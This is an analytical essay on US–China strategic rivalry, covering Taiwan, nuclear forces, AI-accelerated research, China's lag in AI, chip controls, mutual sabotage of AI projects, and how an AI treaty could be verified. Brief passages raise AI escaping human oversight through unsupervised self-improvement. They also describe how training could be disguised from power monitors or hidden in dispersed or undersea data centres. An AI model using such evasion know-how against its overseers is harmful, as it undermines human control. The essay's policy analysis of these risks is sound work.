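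For Washington, the growth of China's nuclear arsenal is more alarming than its size. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silo fields, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). In July a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). In its annual report on China, the Pentagon called the build-up "historic" and said it made the United States increasingly vulnerable (Noury, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, 2025). American advocates of nuclear weapons now cite China's new missiles as a reason to deploy more warheads. China might have 1,000 warheads by 2030, but that would still be only about a quarter of the current American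 stockpile.

Much of this is an ordinary security dilemma that reassurance could ease. Taiwan makes it worse in a way that reassurance can't fix, because each side correctly understands how the other's defensive weapons could work against it. Patriot missiles are among the most defensive weapons and couldn't be used to conquer territory on the mainland, but Beijing objects to them because they make it harder to take Taiwan by force and easier for Taiwan to refuse a settlement. A Chinese nuclear force that can survive an attack is also defensive, but it might persuade Beijing that the United States would not dare to intervene.

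### Is the dispute zero-sum?

Legal title to Taiwan is close to indivisible, because the island either is part of the People's Republic or isn't. If title were the only thing at stake, the dispute would be zero-sum.

For more than four decades, however, the parties have divided up nearly everything else. Almost every government recognizes Beijing, and Taiwan has not declared a new state, but Taipei runs the island. Washington has kept its partners in the western Pacific without fighting China for them, and all three have grown richer from trade. Polls in Taiwan regularly find that a large majority prefers some version of this arrangement, at least for now, to either unification or immediate independence. Chinese leaders would rather have a different arrangement, but they have preferred this one to war since 1979.

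Whether China's leaders still prefer waiting to war depends on where they think Taiwan is heading. Xi has said that the issue can't be passed down from generation to generation. If he believed that Taiwan was drifting away for good, the case for waiting would weaken each year, and war could come to seem the better option. American arms sales make an invasion less likely to succeed but may suggest to Beijing that peaceful unification is hopeless. Withholding weapons has the reverse effect.

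A negotiated union is the obvious alternative, and Beijing has long offered Taiwan "one country, two systems", its formula for Hong Kong. But in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, 27 years before the autonomy it had promised was due to end. Taiwanese voters have good reason to doubt a similar promise, which they could not enforce once Chinese troops had arrived. This enforcement problem would remain even if the legal question of how to share sovereignty were settled.

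### What a war would cost

The best-known public war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), from CSIS. It was played twenty-four times, with the invasion set in 2026 and assumptions that varied, such as whether Japan let the United States use American bases there. The game covered roughly the first three weeks and left out nuclear weapons.

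In most runs China failed to conquer Taiwan. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, between 10 and 20 other large warships and about 3,200 lives. China lost about 138 ships and 10,000 lives, and the war left Taiwan's economy in ruins. China won when Taiwan fought alone. The result also depended heavily on American bases in Japan.

War games are more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting a winner. In one, the United States used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. It has since used other munitions in the Iran war, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) concludes that the depleted American arsenal can no longer deter an attack on Taiwan. That conclusion seems too strong, because deterrence also depends on China's expected losses, which would be enormous even if it won.

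In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated those losses for a war that drew in the United States, halted Taiwan's chip exports and cut trade across the region. In the first year, the world would lose about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of its output. Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40 percent, China's by 16.7 percent and America's by 6.7 percent. A blockade without a war would still cost China 8.9 percent of its output and the United States 3.3 percent. These figures are imprecise because nobody has observed such a war, but under any plausible estimate the losses would be terrible for both countries.

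The estimate can also be used to test the zero-sum view. In a war, China would lose more than twice as large a share of its economy as the United States, so an American government that cared only about relative gains should welcome one. No American government has, and the wish to avoid war explains much of what both governments did in 2026.

This common interest in peace doesn't resolve the dispute over Taiwan, because each side can exploit the other's fear of war. Xi's warnings of "conflict" work only because Trump also fears a war, and American weapons deter Xi only because he fears one too. The dispute is more like a game of chicken, in which both sides do worst if neither yields, than a zero-sum game like poker.

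### AI and the speed of a crisis

Chinese military writers expect a shift to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps find targets, direct drones and advise commanders. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones. The same year, Norinco, a state arms maker, showed a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's AI.

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. It had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has described using drones to turn the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" that would delay an invasion while larger forces arrived. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to make the American military "AI-first".

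Both governments keep their nuclear command systems secret. Kristensen and Korda write that researchers assume AI is used in these systems mostly for support work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and is not used in targeting or launch decisions.

Speed matters because much of each side's force is vulnerable at the start of a war. In the CSIS game, about nine-tenths of the American and Japanese aircraft lost were destroyed on the ground. A commander who expects missiles within minutes has a strong reason to disperse the planes or fire first, and the other side will see preparations for either. AI that combines satellite images, radar and intercepted signals can cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours to minutes. It does this for both sides, so officials would have even less time to avoid what Xiao Qian fears, mistaking a malfunction for an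 attack.

This kind of mistake would be especially likely in a blockade. Chinese coast guard ships, Taiwanese patrol boats and drones from several armed forces would be operating close to one another for weeks, and a drone that misread a manoeuvre could fire the first shot. The leaders' reported understanding that humans should be involved in major military operations would not clearly cover such a shot.

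AI could also slow a crisis down. China would need months to assemble the ships, fuel and blood supplies for an invasion of Taiwan, and better analysis of satellite images would make these preparations harder to hide. Governments can also forgive the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crew. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be a disproportionate response to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. By contrast, after the fatal collision near Hainan in 2001, it took 11 days of diplomacy to bring the American crew home.

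## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

Faster targeting and cheaper drones would change a war over Taiwan, but some people expect AI to settle the whole rivalry. They think the first country with very capable AI will gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, coming second would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, so AI improves faster.
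2. The leading country pulls further ahead, because its better systems design better successors.
3. It turns its lead into overwhelming military or economic power.
4. It does this before its rival can catch up, retaliate or stop it.

The mathematician I. J. Good described the core of this idea in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Evidence from 2026 is fairly strong for the claim that AI speeds up research and much weaker for the claims about power.

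### How much AI research AI does

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. A more direct measure is the share of Anthropic's model development led by its model Claude under human supervision, which rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

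Huxiu also reports that OpenAI's AI agents did the equivalent of half a working day per researcher each day in May, and 5.7 working days by October. Yet in the four weeks to 18 October, each active experimenter ran only 1.68 times as many experiments as in 2025. Agents can design and code more experiments, but OpenAI still needs chips to run them, which may be why experiments increased so much less than agent work.

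The best outside evidence comes from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, its staff concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). But the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

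If the doubling is real, AI must be helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves partly through better methods and partly through more computing power for training. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, so better methods must have. Suppose that methods and computing power each contributed 1 unit to the old pace of 2. To reach a pace of 4 while computing power still contributes 1, methods must contribute 3.

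Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, which gives roughly:

speed of finding methods = √(research work × computing power)

With computing power fixed, finding methods three times as fast takes nine times as much research work. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated twelve. The result depends heavily on METR's figure for the acceleration. If the true figure is 1.4, the same arithmetic gives about three times as much work.

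### Would the lead compound?

Faster research in one country increases its lead in time only if the other country doesn't speed up in the same way soon afterwards. Suppose the United States starts 7 units of progress ahead and both countries gain 1 unit a month. Each country doubles its pace when it reaches 10 units, and again at 30. China stays seven months behind, but the gap grows from 7 units to 14 when China reaches 10, and to 28 when it reaches 30.

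The difference in power can therefore grow even if the delay stays constant. But a constant delay limits how long the leader can exploit any particular advantage, because in this example China always gets the same capability seven months later. A lead is more dangerous to the country behind if the delay gets longer.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. But METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. One doubling of the pace is consistent with both the early stage of an explosion and progress that is about to level off.

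The leader also has to stay in control of the AI it builds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that improves itself unsupervised (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A government that removed human oversight to protect its lead might speed up research and then lose control of the resulting AI. The argument for a decisive advantage usually assumes that this won't happen.

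### How far China trails, and by whose measure

Estimates of how far China trails the American frontier range from almost nothing to most of a year. The table draws on Epoch AI, a research institute; *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI); and two tests by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI, the second of which is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The Stanford figure comes from Caixin Global (2026) and the Bloomberg Intelligence figure from China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Huxiu reports the scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models.

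| Measured by | Date or period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | China 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford University | March 2026 | Best American model ahead by 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind |
| CAISI | June 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with an American model from December 2025 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Best open models 4 to 7 months behind at hacking |
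| Bloomberg Intelligence | September 2026 | Gap of about 3%, down from 15% early in the year |
| Artificial Analysis | 8 December 2026 | Best American model 65 points, best Chinese model 47 |

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On a harder, unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 41.7 and 80.1 percent. Averaging many easy tests makes the leading models look nearly equal because they all get almost everything right.

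Companies can also choose tests that suit them or train their models for public ones. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used some unpublished tests and found V4 Pro closer to an American model released eight months earlier. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to stay ahead, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results.

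On Artificial Analysis's new index, the gap between the best American and Chinese scores grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, because the American score rose by 7 and the Chinese score by 1. December's 18-point gap isn't comparable with the 4-point gap reported in January, because Artificial Analysis changed the index in October to give more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model must complete by itself.

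The most worrying result for China is in the new index's test of autonomous research, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence had credited the same DeepSeek model with narrowing the overall gap to 3 percent. Chinese models may therefore be close behind at answering questions but much further behind at the research that could make a lead compound.

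A single comparison can still mislead because companies release models weeks or months apart, and the gap jumps whenever one side releases a new one. For this reason, scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to compare smoothed trends. The December figures followed a burst of American releases in November. That month, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, still within the range Epoch AI found for earlier years. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models that companies use internally, so they may understate the American lead.

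Hacking ability is a useful check because it has military value. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that top American models averaged 76.2 percent in July on a British and American test of cyberattack skills, while Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 32.2 percent. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and UK AISI found that it performed about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, though neither model completed the hardest network. UK AISI concluded that open models were still about as far behind as in July, but that the hacking ability anyone could download had increased.

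### How methods spread

Chinese companies have stayed close partly by learning from American models. In September 2026 the US government accused six of them of malicious distillation (training their models on a rival's output), "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Washington had made a similar accusation in April. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "baseless".

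The commentary in Huxiu is less defensive. It describes Nvidia's chips and distillation as the "two legs" on which Chinese AI had depended for two years, and complains that Americans are now cutting off both. This suggests that some people in China also consider distillation important, though it is one commentator's opinion and doesn't prove the charge against any particular company.

Distillation helps a follower keep up with models it can query. It helps much less with a model the leader keeps private, and American companies have begun to make their public models harder to copy. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. If the most valuable discoveries now concern how to automate research, a company can benefit from them without selling access to its best system, which would leave rivals with less to copy.

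Other channels are harder to close. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and anyone can study an open model. Sometimes a rival learns a great deal just from knowing that something is possible. China also has many laboratories that can try out what it learns. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that Chinese models were two or three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two or three months behind afterwards. Most outside estimates of the later gap are longer, but even eight months would mean that China had caught up a long way.

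### What chip limits change

American chip controls matter more if AI does the research. A chip shortage already limits how many models a country can train. It would then also limit how many AI researchers the country can run, because each one needs computing power. Huxiu quotes an estimate that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each control computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, five times as much as ByteDance's main AI team has and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek has.

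In Cotra's simple formula, a laboratory with a thirty-sixth of a rival's computing power and equally productive researchers would find new methods at a sixth of the rival's speed. DeepSeek has stayed much closer to its American rivals than this suggests, probably because repeating a discovery is easier than making one. Its efficiency also helps. In May, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But low cost may no longer be a dependable Chinese advantage. By December, one of OpenAI's models scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index for about $1 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 for about $5.

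Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the research institute CAICT, told China Daily that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers spend time adapting their models to each.

Brundage and Werner argued in 2025 that export controls had slowed China but were "only postponing the inevitable", by which they meant a world where both countries have very powerful AI. They noted that a tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by much less than ten times, so the leader cannot pull away for ever by building more data centres. They also thought China could build an enormous data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States if the Communist Party came to see American AI as a threat to its rule.

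Delaying a rival by a year matters little if both countries improve slowly, but it could matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good described, because the leader might make several years' progress in that time. So chip controls could contribute to a decisive advantage even if they only delay China, as long as research keeps accelerating.

### Are both countries running the same race?

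The largest American companies put most of their effort into better frontier models, while Chinese policy puts more emphasis on using AI throughout the economy. In August 2025 China's State Council launched an "AI Plus" programme for industry, science, consumer goods and public services, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a podcast from June 2026, also treats the two countries' strategies as different. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts describe Chinese companies as accepting some loss of performance for efficiency.

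The Chinese approach could be the better route to national power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries have risen less by inventing a technology first than by spreading it through their economies. He argues, for example, that the United States overtook Britain partly because it trained so many ordinary engineers. If AI works the same way, a country with the second-best frontier models could still benefit the most from AI. But if AI starts to speed up AI research dramatically, a country with excellent factory software might find that another country had already gained a decisive lead.

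But China is also competing at the frontier. Its 2017 national plan aims to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and analysts predicted that it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks", according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. The British and American hacking test a few days later made that look optimistic, but a company interested only in factory applications would probably not have built such a large model.

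China's government still seems to expect a long AI race in which self-reliance matters more than this year's ranking. It has limited Chinese companies' purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips in order to build up domestic chipmakers. If it expected the race to be over in two years, it would have strong reason to let them buy every H200 that Washington allowed. It could change its mind, and Brundage and Werner think it might then concentrate its resources in one national champion.

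### From a lead in AI to dominance

To impose its will on China through a lead in AI, the United States would need to be sure that China could not retaliate with its hundreds of nuclear warheads. American AI might help to find mobile launchers and submarines, break into command systems, or guide interceptors. But these efforts would have to work almost perfectly, since a handful of surviving missiles could destroy several cities. American leaders also couldn't rehearse the whole attack, so they would have to rely on simulations to judge whether it would succeed.

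The American nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949 is a partial precedent for a country having a lead it couldn't fully use. Although the United States had the only atomic bombs in the world, it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. The monopoly might have mattered more if the United States had owned thousands of bombs instead of a few dozen, or had been willing to start another war.

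Physical production also takes time, as the delays to the Pentagon's Replicator drones showed. If a Chinese model matches each American one about seven months later, the United States would have very little time to invent, build and deploy a missile shield. Superintelligence might shorten production times by designing better factories and robots to work in them, but no evidence from 2026 shows AI speeding up shipyards as it has sped up programming.

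Hacking is the most plausible exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. A government that alone had a far better hacking system for several months could plant backdoors in its rival's power grid or military networks, and those backdoors could outlast the lead. This is a good reason to worry about even a temporary advantage. But disabling a power grid would leave the rival's missiles intact, and the attacker would have to expect retaliation.

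An economic lead would take longer to produce dominance. If a country automated most office work years before anyone else, it could become much richer and eventually outspend its rival on weapons. But the rival would see this happening and have time to copy the technology, buy it elsewhere or arm itself.

### Would the trailing country sabotage the leader?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI, argue that a country would sabotage its rival's AI project if it believed the rival was about to become dominant. It could begin by spying and secretly spoiling training runs. If that failed, it could attack the project's power supply or even its data centres.

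"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which each country refrains from bidding for dominance in AI because it expects the other to wreck the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. It argues that the great powers are already in this situation, since data centres are large and vulnerable. To make the standoff more stable, it recommends that governments explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and build data centres away from cities.

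If MAIM works, a lead in AI can't be decisive, because the country behind can stop the leader in time, but critics doubt that it works. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies could easily miss a breakthrough or raise a false alarm, particularly if they watch chips and data centres and overlook better algorithms. METR's work supports him. Its staff had eleven weeks of authorised access to Anthropic, and saw much more than a foreign intelligence service usually would, but still couldn't say with confidence whether progress had sped up by 10 percent or nearly tripled.

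Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make a related objection in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. In the Cold War, each side could wait, because it would still have been able to retaliate after an attack, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds. That gives a frightened government reason to strike early.

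Sabotage may also do too little. Engineers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, and a company can keep copies of a finished model in many places. A Chinese missile strike on data centres in Virginia would do more damage, but it would be an act of war against a nuclear power. The threat of such a strike is therefore believable only if Beijing fears American dominance about as much as it fears that war. China might prefer to hit the supply of chips, much of which comes from Taiwan, and Brundage and Werner consider that response possible too.

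Covert sabotage would also make officials more likely to mistake an AI accident for an attack, because both governments would expect interference with their training runs. MAIM is more convincing as a warning that an open bid for dominance could start a war than as a reliable way to prevent one.

### What would make second place tolerable

Either government could tolerate being second in AI if its nuclear force could survive an attack and it could expect to match the leader's present capabilities within a year or so. On the evidence up to early December 2026, China can expect both. Its models have mostly been four months to a year behind American ones, and no public evidence suggests that AI can find and destroy all of its nuclear missiles.

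This judgment would be stronger if the pace of research at Anthropic and OpenAI levelled off as the labs ran short of chips for experiments, or if a Chinese model did as well on autonomous research as American models had six months earlier. Beijing could then safely wait even if Americans stayed ahead in every ranking.

Other findings would make second place much harder to accept. The clearest would be a lag on unpublished tests that grew with each generation of models, from seven months to twelve and then eighteen. A second doubling in the pace of research within a year would also be alarming, especially if the leading companies stopped releasing their best systems. Reliable evidence that AI could track submarines or disable nuclear command networks would be worst, because the trailing country might then lose its deterrent before it could catch up.

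Beijing can see the public rankings but not the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and Washington knows even less about what Chinese laboratories keep secret. Neither knows whether the other is accelerating, which worsens the security dilemma between them.

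## Whether rivals can keep and check an agreement

Each government would worry less about secret progress in the other country if it could check what was happening there. Without verification that the other side is keeping an agreement, even a government that fears disaster may go on racing. When Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). In a stag hunt, enough doubt about whether the other side will hold back rules out restraint.

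The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem. They kept some agreements for decades, but the Soviets broke one of the most important almost as soon as they signed it.

### Cold War precedents

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Sharing them worked because the United States needed nothing in return. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States gained if the Soviet Union copied the lock and lost almost nothing if it didn't. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

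American and Chinese weapons scientists began a more ambitious exchange in the 1990s, on protecting nuclear materials and verifying arms control. It collapsed at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement required both Soviet and American captains to keep their distance, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks. During the 1960s, their crews had repeatedly cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other, and in 1967 Soviet warships scraped an American destroyer twice in two days. After the agreement, officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints. Dangerous incidents became rarer, even when large fleets shadowed each other during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

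The agreement needed no inspectors, because a captain could see a breach from his own bridge and his navy could respond in kind. It also left both countries free to build as many ships as they liked. It was less useful when they disagreed about whether a ship had a right to be where it was, as in the Black Sea in 1988.

Arms treaties required more and needed stronger checks. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. For 13 years, American inspectors also monitored the gate of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors monitored one in Utah. The checks were manageable because missiles are large and come from few factories. The treaty also banned a whole class of missile, so finding a single one would have proved a violation.

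Working out how to check compliance with a limit can take longer than agreeing on the limit. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests in 1974, but Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately, and the treaty did not take effect until 1990. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping the negotiations progress.

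Inspections can expose cheating but can't make a government stop. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. In 2022, months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. New START expired in February 2026.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted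 the breach in 1992.

Cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention was easy because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and fits inside an ordinary building. Other countries could complain only to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating, although Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme.

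### Military talks and unanswered hotlines

China and the United States signed their own maritime agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in January 1998. It set up regular meetings but contained no rules for captains or pilots, and officers often spent the meetings arguing about whether American forces should be near China's coast at all. The fatal collision near Hainan came three years later. The two militaries agreed on rules for encounters in 2014, but these are not legally binding.

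The presidents have had a hotline since 1998, and the defence ministries since 2008. After the Hainan collision, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin.

Chinese officers may stay silent in a crisis because they lack the authority to speak until the Party's leaders have decided on a position. A standing order to a duty officer could fix that. The silence is harder to deal with if China is using it as leverage against American patrols. Chinese officials have long objected that the patrols create the danger, and that a good crisis line would make it safer for them to continue, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

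Calls arranged in advance have gone better. In October 2020 and January 2021, American intelligence suggested that Chinese commanders feared an American attack. Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart both times to tell him that none was coming.

Beijing has also cut off talks to punish Washington. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled the maritime meetings and two other sets of military talks. Most resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. That November its defence minister declined to meet Austin, the first such breakdown in a year, as Robertson (2024) reports in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*.

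The meetings went ahead in 2026. Officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). It was the group's fourth meeting, and China's defence ministry said the aim was to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation" (Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). The maritime talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. Officers reviewed how the two sides had followed the 2014 rules (China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement*, 2026).

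Neither side said in its account of the November meetings whether the two militaries have signed the crisis memorandum they promised in September. The South China Morning Post blamed the slow progress on divisions within the American administration, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026). If the newspaper is right, Beijing isn't always the side causing delays.

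Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI emergency. The record of the hotlines supports their argument, but China cancelled the two countries' maritime meetings in 2022 even though they had been held for more than two decades.

### Promises about fentanyl

China has kept many of its promises about fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, but those promises have achieved less than Washington hoped. In December 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control every variety of the drug, and it did so in May 2019. Direct shipments to the United States fell sharply. Chinese companies then sold the ingredients to Mexican gangs, who made the fentanyl.

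Beijing suspended cooperation on drug control after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, resumed it in late 2023, and placed controls on three more fentanyl ingredients in 2024. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs over fentanyl, then halved them after the Busan meeting in return for Chinese limits on exports of certain chemicals to North America. By September 2026 China had moved to control two more ingredients, and both governments pointed to recent arrests, according to ABC News.

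Anyone can look up whether China has put a chemical on a control list, and Beijing has usually kept promises of this kind. Outsiders have a much harder time seeing how strictly local police enforce the list. Chemists can also switch to an ingredient that isn't on it, and AI developers could similarly get round a ban on one training method by using another.

### What inspectors could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verification of an AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors would have to make sure that known data centres followed the rules, that new chips went only to these centres, and that nobody had hidden chips elsewhere.

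Known data centres are the easiest to check, because inspectors could cut the power if all other checks failed. New chips are also fairly easy to track, since TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips and only three companies make the special memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. They consider only what is technically possible, not legal or political objections.

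Large computing sites are much easier to detect than small ones. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, largely because their cooling equipment is visible. Of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown buyers, and someone could hide many chips among them.

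A power meter in a known data centre could show whether the operator was training a model or running one for customers, because most large training runs repeat the same steps in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Of the eight disguises they tried, only one helped hide training, and even against its strongest form the method caught at least 87 percent of runs within a day. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing power. Real data centres may be messier than the simulation, but the meter would be cheap and would reveal little about the model.

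A government could instead spread its secret chips over many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) looks at how inspectors might find such a network in the United States. A site with 2,000 chips draws 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than a thousand American sites use so much electricity that this would be under a fifth of their total. Inspectors therefore have a limited number of places to search. If they visit n of N possible sites at random, and k of those sites contain secret chips, the chance that they find none is roughly

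(1 − n/N)^k

With 1,000 possible sites and 20 secret ones (an invented figure), about 140 inspections would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. With only five secret sites, it would take about 450.

Whether a 95 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating depends on what the cheater hopes to gain. Under the standard rule the paper uses, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain multiplied by the chance of escaping detection exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. At 95 percent, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the penalty. That would deter almost anyone from cheating on a fishing quota, but it might not deter a government that agreed with Bessent that nothing else would matter once its rival had won.

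*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a government could train a model in a hidden undersea data center with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, though repairs would be extremely difficult. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the construction than of finding the finished site. They could watch the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

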